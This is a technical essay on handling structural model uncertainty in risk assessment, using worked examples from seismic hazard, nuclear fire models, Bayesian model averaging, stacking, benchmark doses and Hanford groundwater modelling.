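In the simplest interpretation, a model's weight is the probability p(Mᵢ) that the model is true. Oakley (2009), in *An Overview of Structural Model Uncertainty*, uses a distinction from the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith to show when this makes sense. The formula applies if one of the listed models is true, but p(Mᵢ) is not meaningful if none is. Risk models are simplifications, so usually none of them is true. Apostolakis used a looser concept, the probability that a model is correct in a given context. Devooght (1998) saw possible difficulties with that too, and instead defined a model's accuracy by its distance from a reference model.

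Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, accepts that models are never true but argues that their weights can still be probabilities. On this view, a model's weight is the probability that it is the best of those considered. Exactly one model must be the best, so the list is mutually exclusive and exhaustive by definition.

This reply defends the weights but not the rest of the formula. Suppose that when one safeguard fails, the other fails in 4% of cases, so that the true risk is 0.0004. Model B is better on relative error, because its figure is too high by a factor of 2.5 while model A's is too low by a factor of 4, but A is better on absolute error, at 0.0003 against 0.0006. The experts therefore have to choose a measure of error before they can say how probable it is that A is best. Even when A is best, the risk need not be 0.0001, because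 that figure is the probability of harm given that A is true. The analyst puts it into the formula where the probability of harm given that A is the best model on the list should go.

On a third reading, which Scherbaum and Kuehn preferred, a weight is a degree of belief that the model is "the one that should be used" (quoted in Zanetti 2023, *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*). Runge, Scherbaum and Riggelsen (2011) turned this into a betting game for probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA) in *Quantification of Expert Knowledge for PSHA Using Graphical Tools*. The expert imagines that someone will reveal tomorrow which model should be used, and chooses between betting on, say, model 3 and betting on a draw from an urn with a known chance of winning. An expert who prefers to bet on model 3 must think it more likely to be the one revealed than the urn is to produce a win. Repeating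 the choice with urns that have different chances of winning narrows down the weight.

The game helps experts give weights consistent with one another, but they cannot use it to check whether the weights are good, because nobody will ever reveal the answer. Describing a model as the one that should be used also doesn't close the gap in Musson's version, since the most usable model may still give the wrong risk.

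Zanetti doubts that experts can give precise weights. Experts on hazard panels often give only verbal assessments, and analysts have some freedom in how they convert these into numbers, which can raise or lower the estimate. Zanetti argues that the issue is whether the evidence supports an exact opinion, in reply to the possible defence that a weight only records an expert's opinion and so can be exact even when the data are poor. People who struggle to give a precise probability for an earthquake are unlikely to find it easier to give one for a model of earthquakes.

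Another option is to leave some of the weight unassigned. Baraldi and Zio (2010), in *A comparison between probabilistic and Dempster-Shafer Theory approaches to Model Uncertainty Analysis*, compared this option with ordinary probabilities in another waste repository problem, in which three assumed experts judged rival hypotheses about groundwater. Dempster-Shafer theory gives each hypothesis a lower weight, called its belief, and an upper weight, called its plausibility. If an expert commits 0.6 to model A and 0.1 to model B and leaves 0.3 open, B's weight lies between 0.1 and 0.4, and the combined risk lies between 0.00019 and 0.00046. This range represents the expert's knowledge more faithfully than the single figure 0.00028, but if the safety limit is 0.0003, it leaves unclear whether the risk is below the limit.

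### Models as a sample

In *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* (2015), Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva drop the requirement that the models be exclusive and exhaustive. They explain why with a game of biased coins. Tim has two coins, which land heads 40% and 30% of the time. Tom has three, with chances of 70%, 70% and 80%. If a boy and then one of his coins are picked at random before every toss, heads will come up 54% of the time in the long run. An earthquake site is more like a game in which the same coin is tossed every time and nobody knows which coin it is. The long-run share of heads is then 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, not 54%. In the same way, the average of the models is almost never the true frequency of strong shaking.

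Marzocchi and colleagues therefore treat the models' results as a sample from a wider distribution, much as a pollster treats interviewees as a sample of the electorate. They calculate the weighted mean and variance of the results, then fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with the same mean and variance. The curve represents how likely different values of the true frequency are, including values that no listed model gives.

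They tried this on the Italian cities of Cosenza and Bologna with 15 models, made by pairing five models of how often earthquakes occur with three models of the shaking they cause. They estimate a 13% chance that the true value lies outside the range of the 15 results. A fitted curve extends beyond that range. *Comprehensive Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Assessment in the Makran Subduction Zone* (2020) uses the same method to fit a continuous distribution to a small number of results.

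The choice of curve matters, as Marzocchi and colleagues found with 7,200 results from a large Californian study. A Beta distribution fitted the results for Los Angeles very well, but those for Redding had two distinct peaks. The results alone don't show which curve is right for Redding. Analysts who think the models represent the uncertainty well should use one that keeps both peaks, while those who think the models cover only two extremes can use a Beta distribution that fills the gap.

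In the safeguards example, a Beta distribution with the same mean and variance as the weighted pair puts about 41% of the probability below model A's 0.0001, 54% between the two models and 5% above model B's 0.001. The weighted list gave no probability to any of those ranges. Two models are far too few for a serious fit, so these figures only illustrate what the method changes.

The method also requires the models to be an unbiased sample of what analysts don't know. This is hard to meet because nobody draws models at random, and modellers often have the same training and data. If every team overlooks the shared cause, the results will cluster around 0.0001, and the fitted curve will be narrow and centred on the wrong value. Marzocchi and colleagues require the weights to allow for correlation between models, but weights cannot correct an omission that all the models share.

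### Near-duplicates and equal weights

Analysts with no strong reason to prefer one model often weight them all equally. This seems neutral, but the answer then depends on how they count the models. If the list contains only A and B, each gets a half. If someone splits B into three variants, say with slightly different descriptions of the maintenance crew's mistake, there are four models and A's share falls to a quarter. In the table, every variant gives the same figure as its original:

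| Models on the list | Total weight of A | Total weight of B | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.00055 |
| A and three variants of B | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.000775 |
| Three variants of A, and B | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.000325 |

The highest estimate is 2.4 times the lowest, although nobody has learned anything new about the plant. Real lists of models are prone to this problem because a popular approach tends to have many published versions, and each looks like a separate model.

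The usual remedy is to give weights to groups of similar models and then divide each group's weight among its members. In the coin game, this means choosing between the boys first. Tim's two coins get a quarter each and Tom's three get a sixth each, which gives the 54%. Equal weights for all five coins would give 58%, because Tom has more coins. Splitting a model into variants does no harm if the weights are genuine probabilities, since the variants have to share the original's probability. Grouping enforces this, but the analyst has to decide which models belong together, and that is seldom as obvious as which boy owns a coin. For instance, two models may use the same earthquake records but different equations, and the analyst must judge whether to give them one share or two.

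## Correcting one reference model with an adjustment factor

Weights help only when there are several models to combine. Often an analyst has one well-developed model and wants to allow for its errors. The adjustment-factor approach, which Zio and Apostolakis applied alongside the weighted list in their repository study, keeps that model as a reference and corrects its result directly. Let Y_ref be the reference model's result, Y the true value and E an uncertain quantity. The correction can multiply the result,

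Y = E × Y_ref

or add to it,

Y = Y_ref + E

If the model were exactly right, E would be 1 in the first form and 0 in the second. The analyst gives E a probability distribution to get a distribution for Y. In the first form, a distribution centred above 1 means the model tends to underestimate Y, and a wide one means its errors vary a lot.

The multiplicative form suits quantities that range over many orders of magnitude, such as accident frequencies. The additive form suits errors of roughly constant size, as when a model overpredicts every temperature by about 20 °C. However, an additive correction can push a small probability below 0, and a multiplicative correction can push a large one above 1.

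The best source for the distribution of E is a record of past predictions and measurements. Each measured value divided by its prediction is one observation of E. Without such a record, the distribution must come from expert judgement, and software may leave that judgement entirely to the user. The National Cancer Institute's *Guidance for Entering User Defined Adjustment Factor* describes a multiplier that users of a US calculator of lifetime radiation risk can set as a single number or a distribution. The default is a fixed value of 1, which leaves the estimate unchanged.

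### A lognormal example

Suppose that analysts have used model A's method, which treats failures as independent, on many other pairs of safeguards, and that records later showed how often both safeguards failed. They divide each true figure by the prediction and take the natural logarithm. The logarithms average ln 2, so the true risk is typically twice the prediction. Their standard deviation is also ln 2, so about two-thirds of the ratios lie between 1 and 4. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, E is lognormal:

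| | E | Risk when model A gives 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.64 | 0.000064 |
| Median | 2 | 0.0002 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 0.00025 |
| 95th percentile | 6.3 | 0.00063 |

This calculation fixes model A's inputs at their central values. To include their uncertainty, the analyst adds the variances of the logarithms of model A's result and E, assuming that the input errors and E are independent. With separate draws, the 95th percentile of model A's result was 4.7 times its median. The ratio is 3.1 for E and 6.9 for the product, which puts the 95th percentile of the risk at about 0.0014. But if the past predictions used equally uncertain inputs, the observed ratios already include input errors, and this step counts them twice.

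### Bias and spread in nuclear fire models

Nuclear engineers use computer models to predict whether a fire would destroy the electrical cables that control a plant. NRC and EPRI's *Nuclear Power Plant Fire Modeling Analysis Guidelines* (2012) explains how to correct the predictions of five such models. (EPRI is the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body.) The corrections come from 26 full-scale fire experiments. For each model and each quantity, such as the temperature of a cable, the calculation has three steps:

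1. Divide each prediction by the matching measurement and take the logarithm.
2. Calculate the variance of the logarithms and subtract the part that comes from errors in the experiments. The square root of the remainder is the model's spread.
3. Calculate the bias factor from the average logarithm, with a small correction for the spread. A bias factor above 1 means that the model predicts too high on average, so it works roughly as the inverse of E.

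The true value then has a normal distribution. Its mean is the prediction divided by the bias factor, and its standard deviation is that mean times the spread.

Suppose a cable fails at 330 °C, and the most detailed of the five models, the Fire Dynamics Simulator (FDS), predicts that it will reach 300 °C. The room was at 20 °C, so the predicted rise is 280 °C. FDS had a bias factor of 1.02 and a spread of 0.13 for such temperatures, which gives a mean rise of 275 °C and a standard deviation of 36 °C. The cable fails if the rise exceeds 310 °C, which has a probability of 16%. Without the correction, an analyst would conclude that the cable survives.

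NRC and EPRI's *Verification and Validation of Selected Fire Models for Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (2016) extended the comparison to more than 300 experiments and newer versions of the models. CFAST and MAGIC, in the table, are simpler programs that divide each room into a hot upper layer and a cool lower one.

| Quantity (bias factor, spread) | CFAST | MAGIC | FDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot gas temperature, natural ventilation | 1.21, 0.38 | 1.13, 0.33 | 1.02, 0.07 |
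| Temperature of a target such as a cable | 1.25, 0.49 | 1.04, 0.38 | 0.99, 0.17 |
| Smoke concentration | 3.42, 0.68 | 3.71, 0.66 | 2.63, 0.60 |

With the new figures for FDS, the predicted temperature is still 300 °C, but the probability that the same cable fails rises to about 29%. It rises because the new comparison showed a wider spread and a slight tendency for FDS to predict too low, and the two changes contribute about equally. The published answer is 40%, but the published inputs do not produce it.

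All three programs greatly over-predict smoke, possibly because they leave out the smoke that sticks to walls and ceilings. Averaging the three would not help, since any weighted average is also too high. Dividing a prediction by the bias factor corrects the error on average, but only for rooms that lose smoke at about the same rate as the test rooms. The normal curve is also a poor choice when the spread is this wide. For CFAST's smoke predictions, it implies about a 7% chance of a negative concentration, which a lognormal curve would rule out.

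The factors apply only to the model versions and conditions tested. In the original experiments, flame length was 0.2 to 1.0 times the ceiling height, so the 2012 guidelines advised against using the models for one sample fire with a ratio of 1.6. The 2016 experiments extended the range to that ratio, which removed the objection. Neither set of experiments included fires starved of air. The original tests also did not show that the models can predict how a fire starts and grows, so analysts often take the fire's heat output from separate experiments.

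NRC and EPRI consider the inputs, above all the fire's heat release rate, a larger source of uncertainty in most cases than the fire models. Structure uncertainty can therefore be the smaller problem, at least where engineers can test a model at full scale. The correction does not replace propagation of input uncertainty, and *Combined Analysis Of Fire Model Uncertainty And Input Parameter Uncertainty* (Overholt and Clouthier, 2014) applies both to hot gas temperatures in plant fires.

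### Updating the factor as evidence arrives

With only a few comparisons, the bias and spread are themselves uncertain. López Droguett and Mosleh (2008), in *Bayesian Methodology for Model Uncertainty Using Model Performance Data*, treat a model's prediction as evidence about the unknown quantity, like a reading from an instrument of uncertain accuracy. The analyst starts with a prior distribution for the model's error and updates it with pairs of predictions and measurements.

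A simple version of the calculation shows how the evidence gradually takes over. Suppose the analyst initially thinks that the model is as likely to be too high as too low, and gives the logarithm of its typical error a standard deviation of ln 2. Individual cases scatter around the typical error by another ln 2. Tests then find that the true value is, on average, twice the prediction:

| Number of tests | Median of E | 5th to 95th percentile for the next case |
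|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 to 5.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.35 to 5.7 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 0.50 to 6.1 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 0.62 to 6.2 |

After 40 tests, the prior hardly matters. More tests would narrow the range very little, because most of the remaining spread is real variation from case to case.

A model's record is less informative when the next case differs from the tests. In *Bayesian Treatment of Model Uncertainty for Partially Applicable Models* (López Droguett and Mosleh, 2014), the calculation also includes experts' beliefs about the model's credibility and quality. An analyst can then widen the distribution for, say, an unusually shaped room, but how much to widen it is a matter of judgement. In *An Integrated Methodology for Assessing Fire Simulation Code Uncertainty*, Ontiveros (2010) instead includes the uncertainty in the program's sub-models as well as its inputs. This gives the analyst a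 better chance of seeing where an error arises than applying a single multiplier to the final result would.

### A correction that varies with conditions

A single factor is crude if a model is accurate in small rooms and poor in long corridors. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, introduced a correction that can differ from one set of conditions to another:

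measurement = ρ × η(x, θ) + δ(x) + measurement error

Here x stands for the conditions, θ for the model's unknown parameters and η(x, θ) for its output. The equation combines both forms of adjustment by multiplying the output by ρ and adding the discrepancy δ(x). *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (2015) explains that Kennedy and O'Hagan assumed a nonzero discrepancy because every program relies on simplifications that do not match reality exactly.

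Nobody knows the shape of δ(x) in advance, so the analyst gives it a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over whole curves, usually one in which nearby conditions have similar discrepancies. A measurement in one room then provides information about similar rooms but very little about different ones. The analyst estimates θ and δ(x) together from the same measurements.

This joint estimation is also the method's main weakness. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, illustrates it with a simple machine from a 2014 paper with Brynjarsdóttir. The model assumes that the work the machine does is proportional to the effort x put into it, or βx. The true efficiency β is 0.65, but friction reduces the real output to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). Suppose an analyst ignores the discrepancy and fits a straight line to measurements with x between 0.1 and 4:

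| Measurements | Estimate of β | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 |

As data accumulate, the analyst becomes more certain of a wrong estimate. With 91 measurements, the true value is more than six standard deviations from the estimate.

Adding a discrepancy term with a general-purpose prior makes the range for β much wider and stops it from narrowing around the wrong value, but the range still misses 0.65. This happens because any value of β can fit the data with a suitable discrepancy. At x = 4, for example, the machine's real output is 2.17. An efficiency of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.43 and an efficiency of 0.5 with a discrepancy of +0.17 both give that output. Both efficiencies can be matched to the output at every other x in the same way, so even unlimited measurements cannot distinguish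 the two explanations.

Within the range of the data, predictions can be right even if the explanation is wrong, because both explanations give the right total. These predictions improve as measurements accumulate. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) likewise describes the method as unstable for estimating parameters but more robust for prediction, and provides theory to support the second point. Outside the range, the two explanations give different predictions, and there are no data on the discrepancy. This is a serious limitation for risk assessment, since severe accidents often involve conditions that nobody has measured.

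The remedies all add information or assumptions. In the machine example, O'Hagan uses the knowledge that friction losses are zero at zero effort and grow as effort increases, which rules out the positive discrepancy that made 0.5 look possible. Another remedy, which *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) attributes to Plumlee, restricts the discrepancy so that it cannot have the same effect as a small change in the parameters. That makes the estimates well defined, but their accuracy still depends on the restriction. According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), the prior for the discrepancy can affect the parameter estimates under the standard method no matter how much data analysts collect.

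### Fixed safety factors

Regulators of toxic substances have long used a much simpler correction. They divide a dose by 10 each time they extrapolate from a few individuals to a large population, from rodents to humans, or from short exposures to long ones. Suppose a small group of rats shows no harm in a short study at a dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Dividing by 10 three times gives a limit of 0.05 milligrams per kilogram a day.

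Carrington (1997), in *An Administrative View of Model Uncertainty in Public Health*, argues that these factors avoid the issue of model uncertainty instead of evaluating it, because their size does not depend on the evidence. (Regulators sometimes use 3 instead of 10 when experts consider the uncertainty smaller.) Carrington, who worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, grants that the method requires almost no resources to apply. It was designed for setting limits, and a cautious rule can be reasonable for that purpose, but the resulting limit is not an estimate of the dose at which harm begins.

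Multiplying fixed factors also makes it hard to tell how cautious the result is. Suppose the true correction for each of the three steps is lognormal, with a median of 1 and a 5% chance of exceeding 10. If the corrections are independent, the 95th percentile of their product is 10^√3, or about 54, so the combined factor of 1,000 is far more cautious than each factor of 10 is for its own step.

In the two-safeguards example, a fixed factor of 10 raises model A's figure to 0.001. The figure would stay at 0.001 even if an inspection found that the safeguards had separate crews, parts and power supplies. An analyst using a distribution for E would shift it towards 1 after the same inspection.

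### Factors compared with weighted lists

An analyst can rewrite a weighted list as an adjustment factor. In the two safeguards example, with model A as the reference, E is 1 with probability 0.8 (model A's weight) and 10 with probability 0.2 (model B's). Its mean is 2.8, and the combined risk is 0.00028, as before. *Integrated treatment of model and parameter uncertainties through a Bayesian approach* (López Droguett and Mosleh, 2013) shows that under certain conditions model averaging and the uncertainty factor are special cases of its Bayesian framework.

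But the factor no longer includes the reason for the difference. An analyst can see from the list that a shared maintenance crew is the possible cause, and so knows what to inspect and fix. Hiring separate crews would reduce the combined risk to 0.0001 if it removed the dependence, but an analyst who had only the factor, with its mean of 2.8, would have no reason to consider it.

A factor can also give the wrong answer when the plant changes. Suppose engineers halve both safeguards' failure rates, and the shared cause, if there is one, still accounts for 10% of failures:

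| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.0001 | 0.000025 |
| Model B | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Weighted list | 0.00028 | 0.00012 |
| Model A × 2.8 | 0.00028 | 0.00007 |

The two methods agree before the change, but afterwards the factor underestimates the risk by about 40%. The correct mean factor for the improved plant is 4.8. Better safeguards make independent double failures much rarer, so a shared cause would account for more of the remaining risk.

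The problem is worse for a pathway that the reference model leaves out. If the model gives a probability of zero, multiplying by any factor still gives zero. Suppose a fire that bypasses both safeguards adds 0.0002 to model A's 0.0001. A factor of 3 reproduces the total of 0.0003. If new safeguards each fail only one time in 1,000, model A's figure falls to 0.000001 and the corrected figure to 0.000003. The fire still adds 0.0002, so the actual risk is 0.000201, 67 times the corrected figure. The additive form can represent the fire, but only if someone has thought of it or has records that show its effect.

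An adjustment factor therefore fits best when one model is clearly better than the alternatives, its track record comes from similar conditions, and the decision depends more on the size of the result than on its cause. Fire models used within their tested range come close to meeting these conditions. A weighted list of models fits better when the credible models differ on how the harm happens, especially if those differences imply different remedies. Analysts can also combine the approaches by giving each model on a list its own correction. Earthquake specialists do something similar when they scale one reference model of ground shaking up and down and give each scaled version a weight.

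## Bayesian model averaging and its limits

Analysts can use data to revise the weights that experts assign to rival models. If the models give different probabilities for the data, Bayes' theorem shows how much the weights should change. In Bayesian model averaging, analysts update each model's weight and inputs with the same data, then average the models' predictions using the new weights.

### From prior weight to posterior weight

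Let D be the data and p(Mᵢ) the weight of model Mᵢ before the data arrive, its prior weight. There are two ways to write the probability that Mᵢ is right and the data turn out to be D:

p(Mᵢ | D) p(D) = p(D | Mᵢ) p(Mᵢ)

Dividing both sides by p(D) gives the posterior weight:

p(Mᵢ | D) = p(D | Mᵢ) p(Mᵢ) / Σⱼ p(D | Mⱼ) p(Mⱼ)

The sum runs over every model on the list and makes the weights add up to 1. The term p(D | Mᵢ) is the model's marginal likelihood, the probability of the data if that model is right. For a model with unknown parameters θ, it is an average over their prior distribution:

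p(D | Mᵢ) = ∫ p(D | θ, Mᵢ) p(θ | Mᵢ) dθ

In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) describe averaging with these weights as optimal if the models on the list include the true model and the priors are correct. Much of the difficulty comes from meeting those two conditions.

### The two safeguards example with data

Suppose that experts again give model A (independent failures) a weight of 0.8 and model B (a shared cause) a weight of 0.2. The plant has since needed both safeguards ten times, and they have never both failed. With inputs at their central values, this record has a probability of 0.9999¹⁰ = 0.9990 in model A and 0.999¹⁰ = 0.9900 in model B. Model A's new weight is

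0.8 × 0.9990 / (0.8 × 0.9990 + 0.2 × 0.9900) = 0.801

The table continues the calculation for longer records and adds a second group of experts who start with the opposite weights.

| Demands without a double failure | Weight of A, starting at 0.8 | Combined risk | Weight of A, starting at 0.2 | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.00028 | 0.200 | 0.00082 |
| 10 | 0.801 | 0.00028 | 0.201 | 0.00082 |
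| 100 | 0.814 | 0.00027 | 0.215 | 0.00081 |
| 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.00014 | 0.602 | 0.00046 |
| 10,000 | over 0.999 | 0.00010 | over 0.999 | 0.00010 |

Each demand without a double failure raises the odds on model A by 0.09%, so doubling the odds takes about 770 such demands. A plant that needs its safeguards ten times a year would take 200 years to reach 2,000 demands, and even then the two groups' estimates would differ by more than a factor of three.

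This is usual with rare events. Every model that gives accidents a low probability predicts a record without accidents, so such a record seldom separates the models, and the answer depends mainly on the prior weights. A double failure would be much stronger evidence, because it is ten times as probable in model B as in model A. One on the first demand would cut model A's weight from 0.8 to 0.29, but the assessment is meant to guide action before one occurs.

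Analysts can sometimes learn faster from a different kind of record. The two models disagree only about how often the second safeguard fails when the first one has failed. Suppose engineers find one safeguard broken on 20 occasions, test the other each time and always find it working. This has a probability of 0.99²⁰ = 0.82 in model A and 0.9²⁰ = 0.12 in model B, which raises model A's weight to 0.96. Twenty well-chosen tests are therefore worth as much as 2,000 ordinary demands. (In 2,000 demands, a given safeguard fails about 20 times, and nearly all the evidence comes from those occasions.)

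### Why needless flexibility lowers a model's weight

A more flexible model, F, has no fixed value for c, the probability that the second safeguard fails when the first has failed. Before the tests, F treats every value of c from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With c at 0, F fits the 20 successful tests perfectly, whereas model A has c fixed at 0.01. Yet F's marginal likelihood is only 1/21, or 0.048, about 17 times lower than model A's 0.82. The marginal likelihood is an average over all values of c, and most of them make 20 successes in a row very improbable.

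The penalty applies only to flexibility that is not needed to fit the data. If the second safeguard had failed in six of the 20 tests, the data would have supported F over model A by a factor of more than a million.

The size of the penalty depends on the prior for c. If the analyst thinks c cannot exceed 0.2 and spreads the prior evenly from 0 to 0.2, the estimate of c after the tests hardly changes, from 0.045 to 0.044, but F's marginal likelihood rises fivefold to 0.24. If A and F started with equal weights, A's posterior weight would be 0.94 with the wide prior and 0.78 with the narrow one.

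Yao and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a parameter has a normal prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10, and the data put its value between −1 and 1. Widening the prior to a standard deviation of 100 or 1,000 would barely change the estimate, but it would divide the model's posterior probability by roughly 10 or 100. Analysts often choose a vague prior to avoid influencing the result. This is usually harmless within one model, but it can decide a comparison between models.

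### Three settings

Statisticians distinguish three settings by how the list of models relates to the true model. In the M-closed setting, the true model is on the list, but nobody knows which one it is. This is realistic mainly for simulated data. In the M-complete setting, analysts can conceive of the true model but cannot put it on the list, perhaps because the calculation would take too long. In the M-open setting, they cannot specify the true model. Most risk models of complex plants and organizations belong in the M-complete or M-open setting.

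Authors draw the line between M-complete and M-open differently. For Yao and colleagues, M-open means that the true model is known to be missing from the list and nobody can write it down. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, reserve the term for cases in which no true model is conceivable. Under either definition, prior weights have their simplest meaning only in the M-closed setting. Software tends to obscure this limit. According to Nold, Meinfelder and Kaplan (2024), in *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking*, programs for Bayesian model averaging typically give all models equal prior weights by default, on the assumption that one of them is true.

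When none of the candidate models is true, more data can make the model average worse. To compare two models with fixed parameters, an analyst can sum the logarithms of their likelihood ratios over independent observations. Each observation adds, on average, the difference between the two models' distances from the truth. This distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's probability. The sum therefore grows in proportion to the number of observations, and the ratio of the models' weights grows exponentially. With enough data, the candidate closest to the truth gets nearly all the weight, even if it is far from the truth. Unknown parameters complicate the sum but usually don't change this result.

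If the true risk is 0.0004, as in the earlier case, it lies between the figures of models A and B, and model B is very slightly closer by the measure above. After a million demands with 400 double failures, model A's weight would be about three in a billion, and the combined estimate would be 0.001. This is clearly wrong, because the observed frequency is 0.0004. The experts' original estimate of 0.00028 was closer.

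### Stacking

The main alternative chooses weights for how well the combination predicts. Stacking began in machine learning as a way to combine single-number predictions, and Yao and colleagues extended it to whole probability distributions. The procedure has three steps:

1. Leave out one observation, fit every model to the rest, and record the probability that each model gives to the missing observation.
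2. Repeat this for every observation.
3. Find the weights, none negative and adding up to 1, that give the combined prediction the highest average log probability.

In symbols, the weights maximize

(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ)

where y₋ᵢ is the data without observation i. Refitting every model n times can be slow, so Yao and colleagues use an approximation that needs only one fit per model in most cases.

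With the million demands above, stacking gives model A a weight of two-thirds and model B a weight of one-third, so the combined risk is 0.0004, exactly the observed rate.

Yao and colleagues show the same contrast in an experiment. They drew data from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1. The eight candidate models were normal distributions with the same standard deviation and whole-number means from 1 to 8, so none was true. As the sample grew to 200 observations, Bayesian model averaging put nearly all the weight on the model with a mean of 3. After only 50 typical observations, that model has about 150 times the weight of the model with a mean of 4. Stacking kept a mixture of models and, over 500 repetitions, gave better probability forecasts on new data except when the samples were extremely small. It could not recover the true distribution, however.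 A mixture with a weight of 0.6 on a mean of 3 and 0.4 on a mean of 4 has the right mean, but its variance is 1.24 instead of 1.

In a variation with 15 observations, adding copies of the model with a mean of 4 increased their share of the weight in Bayesian model averaging and made its predictions worse. Stacking's predictions did not change, because a duplicate adds no new combination to choose from. Stacking therefore avoids the problem that near-duplicates cause when all models in a list get equal weight.

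Bayesian model averaging can perform poorly even when the true model is on the list. In another experiment, the outcome depended on 15 variables, and the candidate models used the first variable, the first two, and so on up to all 15. With large samples, almost every method put its weight on the full, true model, but Bayesian model averaging did not, which Yao and colleagues attribute to the priors on the parameters.

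Theory supports stacking when data are plentiful. Le and Clarke prove that, under certain conditions, its weights approach those with the lowest expected error. Zulj, Jin and Magnusson (2024), in *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators*, prove that for certain regression models, stacked predictions eventually do at least as well as the best single candidate. Both results describe what happens as the amount of data grows without limit. Yao and colleagues found stacking unstable in very small samples, and their approximation was poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter.

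This weakness is severe for rare events. After ten demands without a double failure, the best-scoring combination is the one with the lowest predicted risk, so stacking gives model A a weight of 1 and model B a weight of 0, as it would after just one such demand. Bayesian model averaging handles the same evidence far more sensibly, raising model A's weight from 0.800 to 0.801.

Stacking also cannot fix a set of models in which parts of a whole are treated as rivals. Le and Clarke describe two regression models, each containing one of two unrelated variables that both affect the outcome. If the weights must add up to 1, each model gets a half, and the combined prediction is half the size it should be. Weights of 1 and 1 give the right answer, because the two effects should be added rather than averaged, as should the risks from fire and flood.

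A stacked combination can predict well on average and still fail where it matters, so Nold and colleagues recommend also simulating data from the fitted models and comparing the results with the real data, group by group if necessary. This check can reveal a feature that every model on the list gets wrong, provided that the data contain it.

### Benchmark doses for food safety

Regulators can set limits by dividing a starting dose by safety factors. One choice of starting dose is the benchmark dose, which causes a specified small effect, such as harm to 10% of the animals that would otherwise be unharmed. Experiments test only a few doses, so the estimated benchmark dose depends on the curve that analysts fit to the results. The European Food Safety Authority addresses this dependence with Bayesian model averaging, as described in *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk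 assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022).

The standard list has eight dose-response curves, which give eight models for yes-or-no outcomes such as a tumour. For measurements such as body weight, each curve has two versions, one with normal and one with lognormal variation between animals, which makes 16 models. All models start with equal weights unless the analyst can justify something else. The benchmark dose has a 5% chance of falling below the lower end of its averaged range, and this lower end is the usual starting point for setting a limit.

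In one test, More and colleagues simulated data from one of the 16 models, with five dose groups of 20. That model received a weight of only 0.096, while another received 0.23. The averaged benchmark dose was still close to the true value of about 0.23, at 0.245, with a 90% range from 0.157 to 0.333. Averaging can therefore work well even if it fails to identify the true model, as long as the estimates from the models that share the weight fall on both sides of the true value.

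They also reanalysed a two-year study of thyroid changes in rats, with 50 rats in each group:

| Dose (mg per kg of body weight a day) | Rats affected |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 12 | 34 |
| 30 | 42 |

One of the eight dose-response curves got a weight of 0.40, and the other seven shared the remaining 0.60. The averaged benchmark dose was 4.2 mg per kg, with a 90% range from 2.1 to 8.3. The lower ends of the individual curves' ranges ran from 1.5 to 2.7, so choosing a single curve could have changed the starting point for the limit by nearly a factor of two.

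Because the true curve may not be on the list, the guidance has the analyst run a check before trusting the model average, comparing the best curve with a model that reproduces every dose group's mean exactly. If the best curve fits much worse, the whole list may be wrong. For example, all eight curves either rise or fall steadily with dose, so none can represent a response that rises and then falls. The guidance also advises against changing the priors afterwards to narrow a range that looks too wide, because a narrow prior in the wrong place would make the answer more precise but less accurate.

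*A new Bayesian framework for dose response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (Aerts and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to weaker data. In one small, poorly designed experiment, the Bayesian ranges were stable, while those from a non-Bayesian resampling method varied greatly with the number of resamples. In another case, a prior built from several earlier studies improved the estimate. Earlier studies are a good source of priors for familiar kinds of experiment, but not for novel risks, which have no such studies.

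### Uranium in groundwater at Hanford

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Combined Estimation of Hydrogeologic Conceptual Model, Parameter, and Scenario Uncertainty* (2007) treats uncertainty about the model, its parameters and future conditions in a single calculation. It applies this calculation to Hanford, a former nuclear production site in Washington State with uranium in the groundwater beside the Columbia River.

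They proposed eight models, which differed in whether the river level changed over time, whether water flowed more easily through some layers than others, and whether the sediment held uranium more strongly in some places. They fitted four of these to water levels and uranium concentrations from 1997 to 2004. Each started with a weight of 25%:

| Flow through the ground | Uptake of uranium by the sediment | Total misfit | Posterior weight |
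|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Uniform | 64,662 | 0.00% |
| Varies by layer | Uniform | 60,069 | 98.46% |
| Uniform | Varies by zone | 65,539 | 0.00% |
| Varies by layer | Varies by zone | 60,786 | 1.54% |

The best two models differ by only 1.2% in total misfit, but the odds favor the first by 64 to 1. The second model fitted the measurements alone slightly better. It ranked lower because its values for uranium uptake were further from the researchers' prior estimates and because it had one more parameter. Prior information about the parameters therefore affected the ranking of the model structures.

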